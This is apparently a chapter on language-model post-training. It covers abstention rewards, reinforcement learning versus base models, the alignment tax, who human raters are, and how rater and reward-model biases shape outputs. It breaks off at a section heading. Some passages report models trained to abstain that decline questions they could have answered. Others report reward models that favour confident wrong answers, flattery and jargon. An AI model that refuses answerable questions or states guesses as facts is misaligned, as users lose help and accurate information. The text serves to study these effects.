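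### Three rewards instead of two

A reward that counts only right answers teaches a model never to decline. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, give a correct answer 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, an answer earns

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

on average, so declining pays better whenever $p$ is below 50%. Under a two-valued reward that gives −1 for anything but a correct answer, declining never pays better than guessing.

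The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over four sets of questions that the model had to answer from memory. The last column is what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" as the answer to questions it always failed | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
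| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

With the three-valued reward, the model's correct answers fell by about one percentage point and its wrong answers by 33 points. It must have had fairly good information about which answers were unreliable, but the original model seldom used it. The SFT version trained with "I don't know" answers declined almost as often but got far fewer questions right, even though Wei and colleagues had assigned that answer only to questions the model failed in all of 256 attempts. It had evidently learned to decline many questions it could have answered.

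*DeclineCraft* (2026), a test in which models receive retrieved documents along with each question, allows a rough estimate of how many correct answers such caution hides. A version of Qwen2.5 3B fine-tuned to abstain answered 22.7% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 49.1% for the original. The fine-tuned version declined 56.4% of the answerable questions, and the original had answered 43.2% of those declined questions correctly. Multiplying the two percentages shows that declining these questions accounts for about 24 points of the 26-point fall. The fall therefore came mostly from declining questions the original had answered correctly, although the accuracy scores alone could suggest that training had destroyed half the model's ability.

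### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards greatly improves models' scores in maths and programming. To find out whether it teaches them anything, researchers compare how often the trained model and its base model succeed at least once in $k$ attempts. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

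averaged over all the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but that base models matched or overtook them as the number of attempts rose to 256 or more. Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems out of 100 on any attempt, and no chance of solving the other 20. It scores 4% with one attempt and 80% with 256. If training makes it solve 50 of those 80 problems every time and the other 30 never, it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Training has made this model far more useful when it gets only one attempt, but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

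In contrast, a model trained by distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts. This makes sense because an example solution shows every step, whereas a right-or-wrong reward conveys at most one bit of information about an answer the model had to find by itself. A rater's choice between two answers also conveys at most one bit.

The main objection is that some of the base model's successes may be lucky guesses. Many maths problems have a short numerical answer, which a model can reach through faulty reasoning in 256 attempts. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that training with verifiable rewards favours correct reasoning and makes such guesses rarer. If so, the base model's success over many attempts overstates what it can do. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*,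 noted that released reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, so their abilities are poor evidence of what reinforcement learning achieves on its own. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base abilities if the training follows a curriculum.

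Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. Earlier studies had reported that models improve even with random or deliberately wrong rewards. Wu and colleagues tested this with two models on several kinds of problem:

| Accuracy (%) | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths (MATH500) | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
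| Llama 3.1 8B, maths (MATH500) | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, logic puzzles (SynLogic) | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |

Random rewards can't teach a model maths, so the 17 points Qwen gained from them must have come from ability it already had. A reward for the right answer format raised its score almost as much, to 55.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that poor rewards work only where the base model already succeeds often when given many attempts. Qwen may also have seen the maths problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases. But both models also improved with random rewards on a set of reasoning problems that neither could complete from partial text, so memorisation can't be the only cause.

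The results on logic puzzles look more like learning. Early in training, Qwen often failed every puzzle in a batch. By the end it solved 42.6% of the puzzles, but only when the rewards were correct. This is accuracy on a single attempt, however, and the base model might have found the same solutions in thousands of tries. We also can't conclude much about facts from a gain in reasoning, because a model can't work out where Oasis first played by reasoning alone.

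### The alignment tax

Post-training can reduce a model's abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. In InstructGPT, mixing pretraining text into the training reversed much of the decline. This result doesn't show whether the model had lost knowledge or the ability to use it, because training on ordinary text could protect either. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) found hardly any alignment tax, since the model's average score on multiple-choice exams was nearly the same before and after post-training. But these exams test whether a model can pick out a fact, and it may still have become worse at producing one.

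In the more recent *TruthRL* results, Llama's share of correct answers from memory fell from 32.1% to 20.7% after RLHF. The model also declined more questions, but that can explain at most 6.7 points of the 11.4-point drop, so wrong answers must have replaced some of the right ones. When the model was given retrieved documents with the questions, RLHF raised its accuracy from 37.7% to 42.9%, so the training had made it worse at supplying the facts itself, not at answering questions in general. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from memory fell by only 0.9 points under the same method, so the loss varies a great deal between models.

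We can't tell from these scores whether Llama lost the facts or only became worse at recalling them. To find out, someone would have to give both versions the kind of passage that WikiProfile uses and check whether the missing answers came back. Until then, the drop is evidence that preference training can harm recall, but not that it erases what the model has encoded. Such a drop isn't inevitable, because the reasoning models that Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues tested generally recalled facts better than ordinary assistants from the same families.

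### Forgetting how to say "I don't know"

For one ability, admitting ignorance, there is evidence that distinguishes lost knowledge from knowledge that is hard to access. Assistants often learn to admit ignorance through RLHF, and later SFT for a special purpose can undo this. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA. The model then tended to invent answers to unanswerable questions, such as those with a false premise. Yet a linear probe trained on the original model's activations still separated answerable from unanswerable questions when applied to the fine-tuned model.

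They also found that the model began to refuse such questions again after only 60 steps of extra training, which they take as a sign that it had kept its ability to tell which questions it couldn't answer. Their own figures make this argument look weaker than the one from the probe. A model that has recovered this ability should refuse unanswerable questions much more often than answerable ones. But the extra training made the model refuse both kinds more often, and on questions about things that don't exist, the gap between the two refusal rates fell from 13.8 percentage points after the fine-tuning on HotpotQA to 8.9.

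Shi and colleagues had more success when they restored selected neurons to their values from before the fine-tuning and adjusted them slightly to fit the rest of the network. The difference in refusal rates rose to 35.8 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell only slightly, from 30.7% to 30.3%. So the fine-tuned model still had most of what it needed to tell these questions apart, but a limited set of changed weights kept it from acting on the difference.

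A model can recognise that a question has no answer more easily than it can judge whether it has stored a particular fact, because the wording often shows that the question is unanswerable. Fu and colleagues tested the second ability by asking models whether they could answer ordinary trivia questions. In Qwen2.5 3B, SFT on new facts lowered the AUC of these judgements from 0.739 to 0.519, which is close to guessing. Training the model on whether its current answers were right raised the AUC to 0.790 and kept nearly all of the newly learned facts. Because this is higher than the original score, at least part of the improvement was new learning rather than recovery of the old judgement.

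## Who are the people whose ratings train the models?

An error that raters miss can earn as much reward as the truth, so a model's answers depend partly on what its raters know, what the developer tells them to look for and how much time they have. The best-documented raters are the contractors who worked on InstructGPT and the crowdworkers who rated answers for Anthropic, both from 2022. Developers have published far less about their current raters.

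### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Ouyang and colleagues describe a screening test with four parts. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent or political passages. They ranked several answers to the same prompt. They wrote their own answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers wanted roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings and a grade of 6 for the written answers, but applied these limits loosely.

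This test favoured people who already agreed with OpenAI's researchers, and no part of it specifically measured whether they could tell true statements from false ones. But it may have had little effect on the broad results. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened group did.

The instructions probably mattered more. While the contractors were producing the training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so a fluent answer could win even if the rater had noticed a mistake in it. For the final evaluations, OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Under the evaluation instructions, for example, an answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should reject the premise. Even then, the contractors could prefer a slightly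 less truthful answer if it was much more helpful and the subject was not risky, as medicine and law are.

Only 19 contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 14 were under 35 and 17 had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Ten (53%) gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. They probably included some of the Bangladeshis, because the published list of answers has no entry for South Asia. The survey did not ask where people lived, though Chalkidis reports the 53% as the share of raters based in Southeast Asia.

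Of the 19 contractors surveyed, 17 agreed that their pay was fair and none disagreed. However, the survey covers only about half the team, and contractors who liked the job may have been more willing to fill it in.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser way of choosing raters. The researchers invited experienced US workers from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with Anthropic's models. About 20 workers soon accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of their conversations and kept those who wrote well and on varied subjects, because they expected such people to judge answers well too. They did not select workers by how well the workers' choices matched anyone else's, and when they checked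 later, the researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time.

With further recruits from Upwork, this produced a group of around 30 "select" workers, who received the most important tasks and talked to the researchers daily. A larger group from MTurk mostly did red teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful answers.

OpenAI's contractors mainly judged answers to questions that customers had written. Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages and chose the better of two replies at each turn (in red teaming, the more harmful one). These workers knew what they wanted from the model, but people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so a worker who was wrong about a fact could reward the model for agreeing. Shapira and colleagues suspect this happens when people rate answers to their own questions.

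Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but they did tell them that "lying isn't helpful", and a longer set of instructions gave examples. If someone asks for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, a model without internet access can't look it up, so the workers should never reward the reply "$317". A good reply would admit this and estimate a few hundred dollars. The instructions also warned against invented statistics, such as a claim that 70% of people with several pets have trouble getting them to live together.

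Under instructions like these, raters should reward a model for being open about the limits of its knowledge, but the workers followed them only in part. Bai and colleagues did not expect the workers to check many facts, and report that the workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

The reward models trained on their choices had a similar weakness. In one test, about how US presidential elections work, the reward model strongly preferred a polished answer that wrongly gave the total number of electors as 270, the number needed to win, to one that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers, so the answers may have differed from the model-written text the reward model had learned from. But in its two other confident mistakes in this set of tests, it also preferred a misleading answer to an honest "I don't know".

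### Whose demographics are these?

Anthropic surveyed its select workers and the larger group separately. The table compares them with OpenAI's contractors, in per cent of those who answered:

| | InstructGPT contractors (19 people) | Anthropic, select workers (28) | Anthropic, general workers (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44 | 46 | 52 |
| White | 32 | 68 | 82 |
| Under 35 | 74 | 46 | 25 |
| Under 45 | 84 | 89 | 59 |
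| With a degree | 89 | 71 | 64 |

Chalkidis describes Anthropic's raters as 68% White, about 80% aged 45 or younger, and more than 70% with a degree. The race and degree figures describe only the 28 select workers, and the age figure fits neither group.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the wider red team of 324 people, of whom 115 answered the survey. The paper's text gives 79% White and 66% with a degree, which does not match its table. The percentages match the general and select workers combined (113 and 94 of 143 people), so they probably come from there. The paper cites US Census figures of 75.8% and 32.9% for comparison, so the raters were about twice as likely as other Americans to have a degree. Only one of the 115 identified as Hispanic or Latino.

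All these surveys count each person equally, although some people contributed far more than others. About 50 members of the red team carried out roughly 80% of its attacks. Because the surveys were anonymous, even Anthropic can't work out the age or education of the people who produced most of its data.

Ganguli and colleagues report that MTurk workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could complete at least two sets an hour, which made their hourly pay at least $15–19. Upwork workers received $20 an hour, and California's minimum wage was then $15. MTurk and Upwork each supplied about half of the select workers, but the MTurk half made 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. Bai and colleagues attribute this to MTurk workers taking on more tasks and to a payment scheme that encouraged quick conversations; under such a scheme, a worker who stops to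 check a fact earns less per hour.

### What developers no longer publish

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project that trained models to write summaries, names and thanks the contractors who served as raters. Developers have since become less open. Chalkidis checked the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions, including how the developer chose its raters and who set the objectives, and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama came with detailed information.

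On the raters themselves, the trail goes cold quickly:

| Model family | Early documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Number, screening, instructions and a survey | Nothing further from GPT-4 on |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Recruitment, instructions and a survey | "Data work platforms" recruit and manage the workers |
| Llama (Meta) | Tests of reading, writing and judgement, but no numbers or demographics | A mention of "vendors" |
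| Gemini (Google) | Diversity considered in some projects | Nothing further |
| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing |

Even Meta's tests may not have applied to the people who compared answers, because the Llama 2 paper describes those tests in connection with writing example answers.

Chalkidis accepts that commercial secrecy may be one reason developers publish little about how they collect ratings, but suggests others. Developers now write mainly about reasoning, images and tool use, their methods for collecting ratings may have changed little, and models have taken over some of the work. The survey ends with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Chalkidis notes that it is unclear from the most recent documents whether developers still use human ratings at all.

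### Professionals by the hour

Developers still appear to pay for a great deal of human judgement. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to train AI models, took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. The company sought astronomers, psychologists, lawyers, bankers and comedians, among others. It offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour, poets up to $150 and a video editor up to $45.

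By August 2026, Mercor said it was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts their number at 30,000. That averages about $133 a day each, or three hours' pay at the video editor's top rate. Most must be working part-time, earning much less than the advertised maximum, or both.

These numbers can't be compared directly with the 40 contractors of 2022, because much of the work is not strictly rating. The video editor, for example, wrote captions for clips and judged videos made by a model. A car journalist who had lost his job after more than 20 years spent 20 to 30 hours a week criticising news articles written by a model. Mercor is also only one of several suppliers, and professionals are only part of the workforce. Chalkidis cites press reports since 2023 of developers outsourcing such work around the world, mainly to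 poorer countries.

Applicants to Mercor first talk to an AI interviewer. Those who get the job must install software that tracks their time. The company says this ensures that they work the hours they bill and don't have an AI write their criticism for them, which a spokeswoman said some had been caught doing. When that happens, a developer that paid for a lawyer's opinion is training its model on another model's judgement.

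One academic thought her contract gave a client free use of her existing and future papers. When she asked for changes, an AI assistant replied that the contract could not be changed. Mercor says the terms cover only material a worker chooses to use in a project. Several contractors were uneasy about training a system that might replace them. Mercor answered that many of its experts already see AI as inevitable in their field and feel responsible for making it accurate. A lawyer who had worked for three such firms found the job rewarding and said it had taught her the limits of AI.

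Expert raters miss fewer errors in their own field. A dermatologist will spot mistakes about skin disease that a crowdworker would let through. But experts can help only with the questions they are paid to review, and when comparing two answers, they can choose only from what the model has written.

### From choosing an answer to writing the criteria

One way to get more out of an expert is to ask for a rubric, a list of marking criteria for a particular question. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and an answer's reward is

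$$R = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. In the example about Australia's capital, an expert might give 5 points for naming Canberra and −5 for naming any other city. Both the blunt "Canberra" and "possibly Canberra, but please check" then score 5, the fluent paragraph about Sydney scores −5, and another quiz question scores 0.

These scores also measure whether an answer is good on its own, which a comparison does not. They are less affected by raters' preference for confident answers, because a hedged answer scores as high as a blunt one unless someone adds a criterion against hedging.

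Only the person who writes the rubric has to know the capital of Australia, so a model can do the marking, and an hour of an expert's time can determine the rewards for thousands of answers. But a rubric covers only what its author foresaw. An answer that names Canberra and then gets its population wrong by a factor of ten would still receive full marks.

Rubrics have precedents. InstructGPT's contractors graded each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Chalkidis found no sign that OpenAI used the yes-or-no answers in training. For Qwen 2.5, Alibaba gave its raters six criteria, including truthfulness and conciseness. These were the same for every question, so they did not include the facts a rater would need to judge whether a particular answer was true. Developers publish so little about comparisons or rubrics that it is hard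 to establish how far they have moved from one to the other.

### Users, staff and other models

Ordinary users also shape the training, sometimes without rating anything. OpenAI's customers wrote 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model and all of those used in reinforcement learning. Contractors ranked the answers, so OpenAI apparently did not collect preferences from customers who had received no instructions. Chalkidis wonders how it did so, but the figures in question count only who wrote the prompts. The customers decided which subjects the model was trained on, and more than 96% of the prompts from customers and contractors were in English.

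In other cases users do the judging. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons supplied part of the reward for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons drawn from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, where readers vote on each other's posts, and then on its crowdworkers' choices. Meta also used Stack Exchange data for Llama 2, along with comparisons published by OpenAI and Anthropic, including the choices of a few dozen people Anthropic hired in 2022.

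Company staff have the most influence where models do the rating, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Some of its written principles draw on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and in others Anthropic asks the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Anthropic presents written principles as an advantage because they make the values explicit, rather than leaving them to be inferred from thousands of raters' choices. It added a principle about disability rights for Claude 3, probably based on an experiment in which about 1,000 US adults helped draft a constitution.

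Principles of this kind contain little about particular facts. A model told to prefer the more truthful answer has to use its own knowledge to choose, so it may share the errors of the model it is rating. For GPT-4, OpenAI used model-made comparisons to address a narrower problem, in which answers add information missing from a text the user has supplied. These additions are easier to judge because the rating model can check each claim against the text.

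### Who decides what

For the two projects of 2022, the documents are detailed enough to show who made each decision:

| Decision | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an answer good | Researchers, in written instructions | Researchers in outline, crowdworkers in detail |
| Which questions to ask | Mostly customers | Crowdworkers |
| Which answers to compare | The model wrote them | The model wrote them, and Upwork workers could edit some |
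| Which answer is better | Contractors | Crowdworkers |
| Which judgements to use | Researchers left out ties | Researchers left out the weakest preferences |
| Helpfulness or harmlessness | Researchers put helpfulness first | Researchers chose how to mix two sets of comparisons |

The raters decided only which answer was better, and OpenAI's raters first had to pass a test of how well they agreed with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general. Bai and colleagues thought researchers should not settle such questions alone, and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might oversee the data. Three years later, Chalkidis found several academic proposals for giving the public a say, but no major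 developer that had adopted one in its regular training.

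## How do the raters' judgements show in what a model says?

Raters often disagree, but training turns their choices into a single set of probabilities used for every user. An answer that only a narrow majority of raters prefer can become the one the model gives almost every time, and a quality they only slightly favour can become a habit. It is hard to prove that a particular habit came from the raters, because the pretraining text and the reward model also shape what a model says.

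### From a split vote to a single answer

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63%. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Raters would reach 73% if every comparison split them 84 to 16, since 0.84² + 0.16² is 0.73. In practice, some comparisons are probably close to unanimous and others close to even.

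Agreement also depends on what raters are judging. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers look for ten kinds of error in texts such as summaries and product descriptions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer, but 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error, which takes more knowledge or time to spot than a refusal.

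Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that her business plan is unlikely to work. Answer A advises telling her, answer B advises against it, and 60% of raters prefer A. A's reward is then higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4). If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the ideal trained model gives them in the ratio

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the model gives answer A 60% of the time, just as the raters would. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives A 69% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, 98%. The raters' opinions are the same in all three cases, so the developer's setting for the penalty determines how often users see the minority's answer.

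Some developers combine several ratings of the same pair by majority vote before training. The data then record A as the winner every time, and even a model trained with $\beta = 1$ will hardly ever give answer B. Even without the vote, the reward model can't distinguish a case where the same 40% of people always prefer B from one where everyone wavers.

Released models do show this kind of uniformity. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote about 2,300 dilemmas in which a user asks for advice on two opposite courses of action. Ten people chose between the actions in each dilemma, and 25 models each answered it 20 times. Where the people split evenly, a model still chose the same action in more than 91% of its 20 answers on average. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the more frequent side would come up about 59% of the time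 on average.

The prompt required the models to choose one action, so they may present both sides when users don't insist on a choice. Taubenfeld and colleagues also don't compare base models with post-trained ones here. Their result fits the arithmetic of the 60–40 example, but other parts of training could produce the same uniformity.

### What raters reward besides correctness

Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group of people to rate the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. An otherwise pleasing text can therefore get a good overall rating even if it contains a false statement.

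In a second experiment, they told models to write either cautiously or assertively and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who rated the answers. They also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

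The researchers acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality, but this doesn't show which caused the other. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. This fits the idea that human feedback makes models more assertive, but Llama 2 also differed from the others in many ways besides its training with RLHF.

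Later tests found a similar bias in reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of answers to factual and reasoning questions. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same wrong answer with it. When the correct answer contained the phrase, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on scores from such reward models pushes it to state its guesses as facts.

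Length has a less consistent effect. An older reward model did no better than chance at telling right from wrong maths solutions of ordinary length, but usually chose the right one when Fein and colleagues padded it from about 170 words to nearly 480. Several newer reward models sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long right one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and had apparently overcorrected.

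A reward model can also exaggerate a preference that raters hold only weakly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges. Across the five features, the models' choices differed from the majority choice of three human raters in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

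In a sample of the reward models' training data, the answer with jargon had won 54.4% of the comparisons in which only one answer contained any. The figure for lists was 65.5%. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues added these features artificially, people slightly disliked them on average, while a reward model gave clearly higher scores to answers that had them. Jargon may often appear in answers that are better for other reasons, such as greater detail. A reward model that learns to give higher scores for the jargon itself will do so even where raters would not prefer it.

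Correcting one such preference can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning and subtracted points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open trivia questions right. Its score on the multiple-choice MMLU exam stayed the same. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the change.

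The unchanged exam score suggests that the model had become worse at producing facts but had not lost many of them, though the trivia questions and the exam cover different facts. Short answers may also leave out background details that would have helped the model recall the right name or date. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

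### Do raters like the word "delve"?

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and a popular explanation is that raters like them. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward tested this explanation in two steps. They began by giving Llama 3.2 3B Base and its Instruct version the first halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020 and asking for continuations. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

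These words must have become more common after pretraining. The comparison can't show that preference training was responsible, because Meta also trained the Instruct model on example answers. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause and tried to confirm this with human raters.

Researchers had the Instruct model write many versions of the same abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version contained far more of the overused words than the other. They asked 400 people from countries in the Global South, where developers often hire raters, which version they preferred. After excluding nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the researchers had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

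If that figure is right, a tiny preference could still have a visible effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the ideal model turns 52.4% into 72%. But the figure is uncertain. In a simple test that treats every rating as independent, it is significantly above 50%. The ratings were not independent, though, because each person judged up to 20 pairs and there were only 30 pairs in all. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that accounts for this, but the significance they report is for a comparison with zero instead of 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true preference could plausibly be anywhere between 49% and 56%.

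The experiment also didn't test "delve". Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained one of 21 notorious words, because readers had begun to react against them. They kept "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most. Participants chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and participants may have recognised the word as typical of AI. Even so, the result is some evidence against the theory, because the word with the largest increase was, if anything, unpopular.

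Other writers have extended the explanation to whole phrases. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) covers the pattern "not X, but Y", in which a writer appears to correct a statement for emphasis. It describes human feedback as probably the decisive cause, with marketing copy in the pretraining text also contributing. But it doesn't compare base models with post-trained ones, and it describes its case as inferred from the studies of single words.

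If raters do prefer these words, their reasons are unclear. Most of the words were already becoming more common, and raters tend to be young, so the preference might reflect a generational change in the language. Some commentators have suggested that the words are common in the raters' own dialects of English, but follow-up research has not confirmed this. Juzek and Ward also suggest that raters who skim an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

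### Opinions and cultures

Researchers can also look for the raters' influence by comparing a model's answers to opinion questions with surveys of many groups. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from US opinion polls to a range of models. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback gave answers closer to the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans than base models did. In the answers of one of them, DaVinci003, President Joe Biden's approval rating was over 99%, higher than it would be in any broad group of Americans.

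The raters' backgrounds explain this shift only in part. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey had a degree, which fits the shift, but few were American. The model's opinions could also come from OpenAI's researchers, who preferred raters who agreed with them, or from the example answers.

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared how models handled English dialects, other languages and opinions from different countries before and after post-training. Post-training created disparities between the dialects and between the countries' opinions, though it improved the models' abilities in several languages. Developers had mostly intended to make the models more helpful, but the training also changed whom the models served well.

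Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues later collected preferences from a much broader group for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate the answers of 21 models in live conversations. Participants also described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a model, so researchers can compare the ratings of different groups. The choice of participants affected which models ranked highest.

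Recruiting different people can't solve the problem if they all have to choose between similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a study of about 15,000 people from five countries, whose preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. If both answers to a question about family duties put personal freedom first, a rater who values tradition can't express that preference, and the reward model can't learn it. The researchers therefore had models write deliberately varied answers for raters to compare. The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains nearly 200,000 comparisons.

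These datasets show that people in different places want different things from a model. To measure how much the raters' identity changes what a model says, a researcher has to train otherwise identical models on different groups' choices. The experiment with 297 versions of Llama 3.1 8B came close to doing this, and some of those versions had the same political preference despite very different training data. A model's opinions are therefore an unreliable guide to the opinions of the people who trained it.

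### Traits that the raters didn't supply

Some of what looks like the raters' preferences comes from the reward model. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on human comparisons, so it starts with that model's tendencies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of those tendencies survives the further training.

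Researchers scored every word in the reward models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". Another, built on Meta's Llama, gave them to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than those built on Gemma. The Llama and Gemma language models themselves differed in the same way before any post-training.

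Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both base models, with identical data and settings. The difference narrowed early in training but remained after 77,000 comparisons, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 or more. Another group's reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, still showed a large difference after more than 630,000 comparisons.

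The raters can't have caused a difference between two reward models that learned from the same choices. But the two models became more alike during training, so the choices did influence them. The tests mostly used one-word answers to questions about values, so they reveal little about how a reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" would score a paragraph on tax law.

Pretraining can therefore affect the final model through both the probabilities the model starts with and the rewards. This may help explain why models from different companies resemble one another. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families, the answers agreed at least 83% of the time on average, even on dilemmas that split people evenly. The companies may well have used different raters, but they probably trained on much of the same web text. The agreement could also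 come from companies using similar instructions or learning from one another's models.

Some studies compare a model with its base version, as Juzek and Ward do, and as Tam does for partisan features in Llama. These comparisons can't separate the raters' influence from that of the example answers or of the model the reward model was built on.

### The conditions under which raters work

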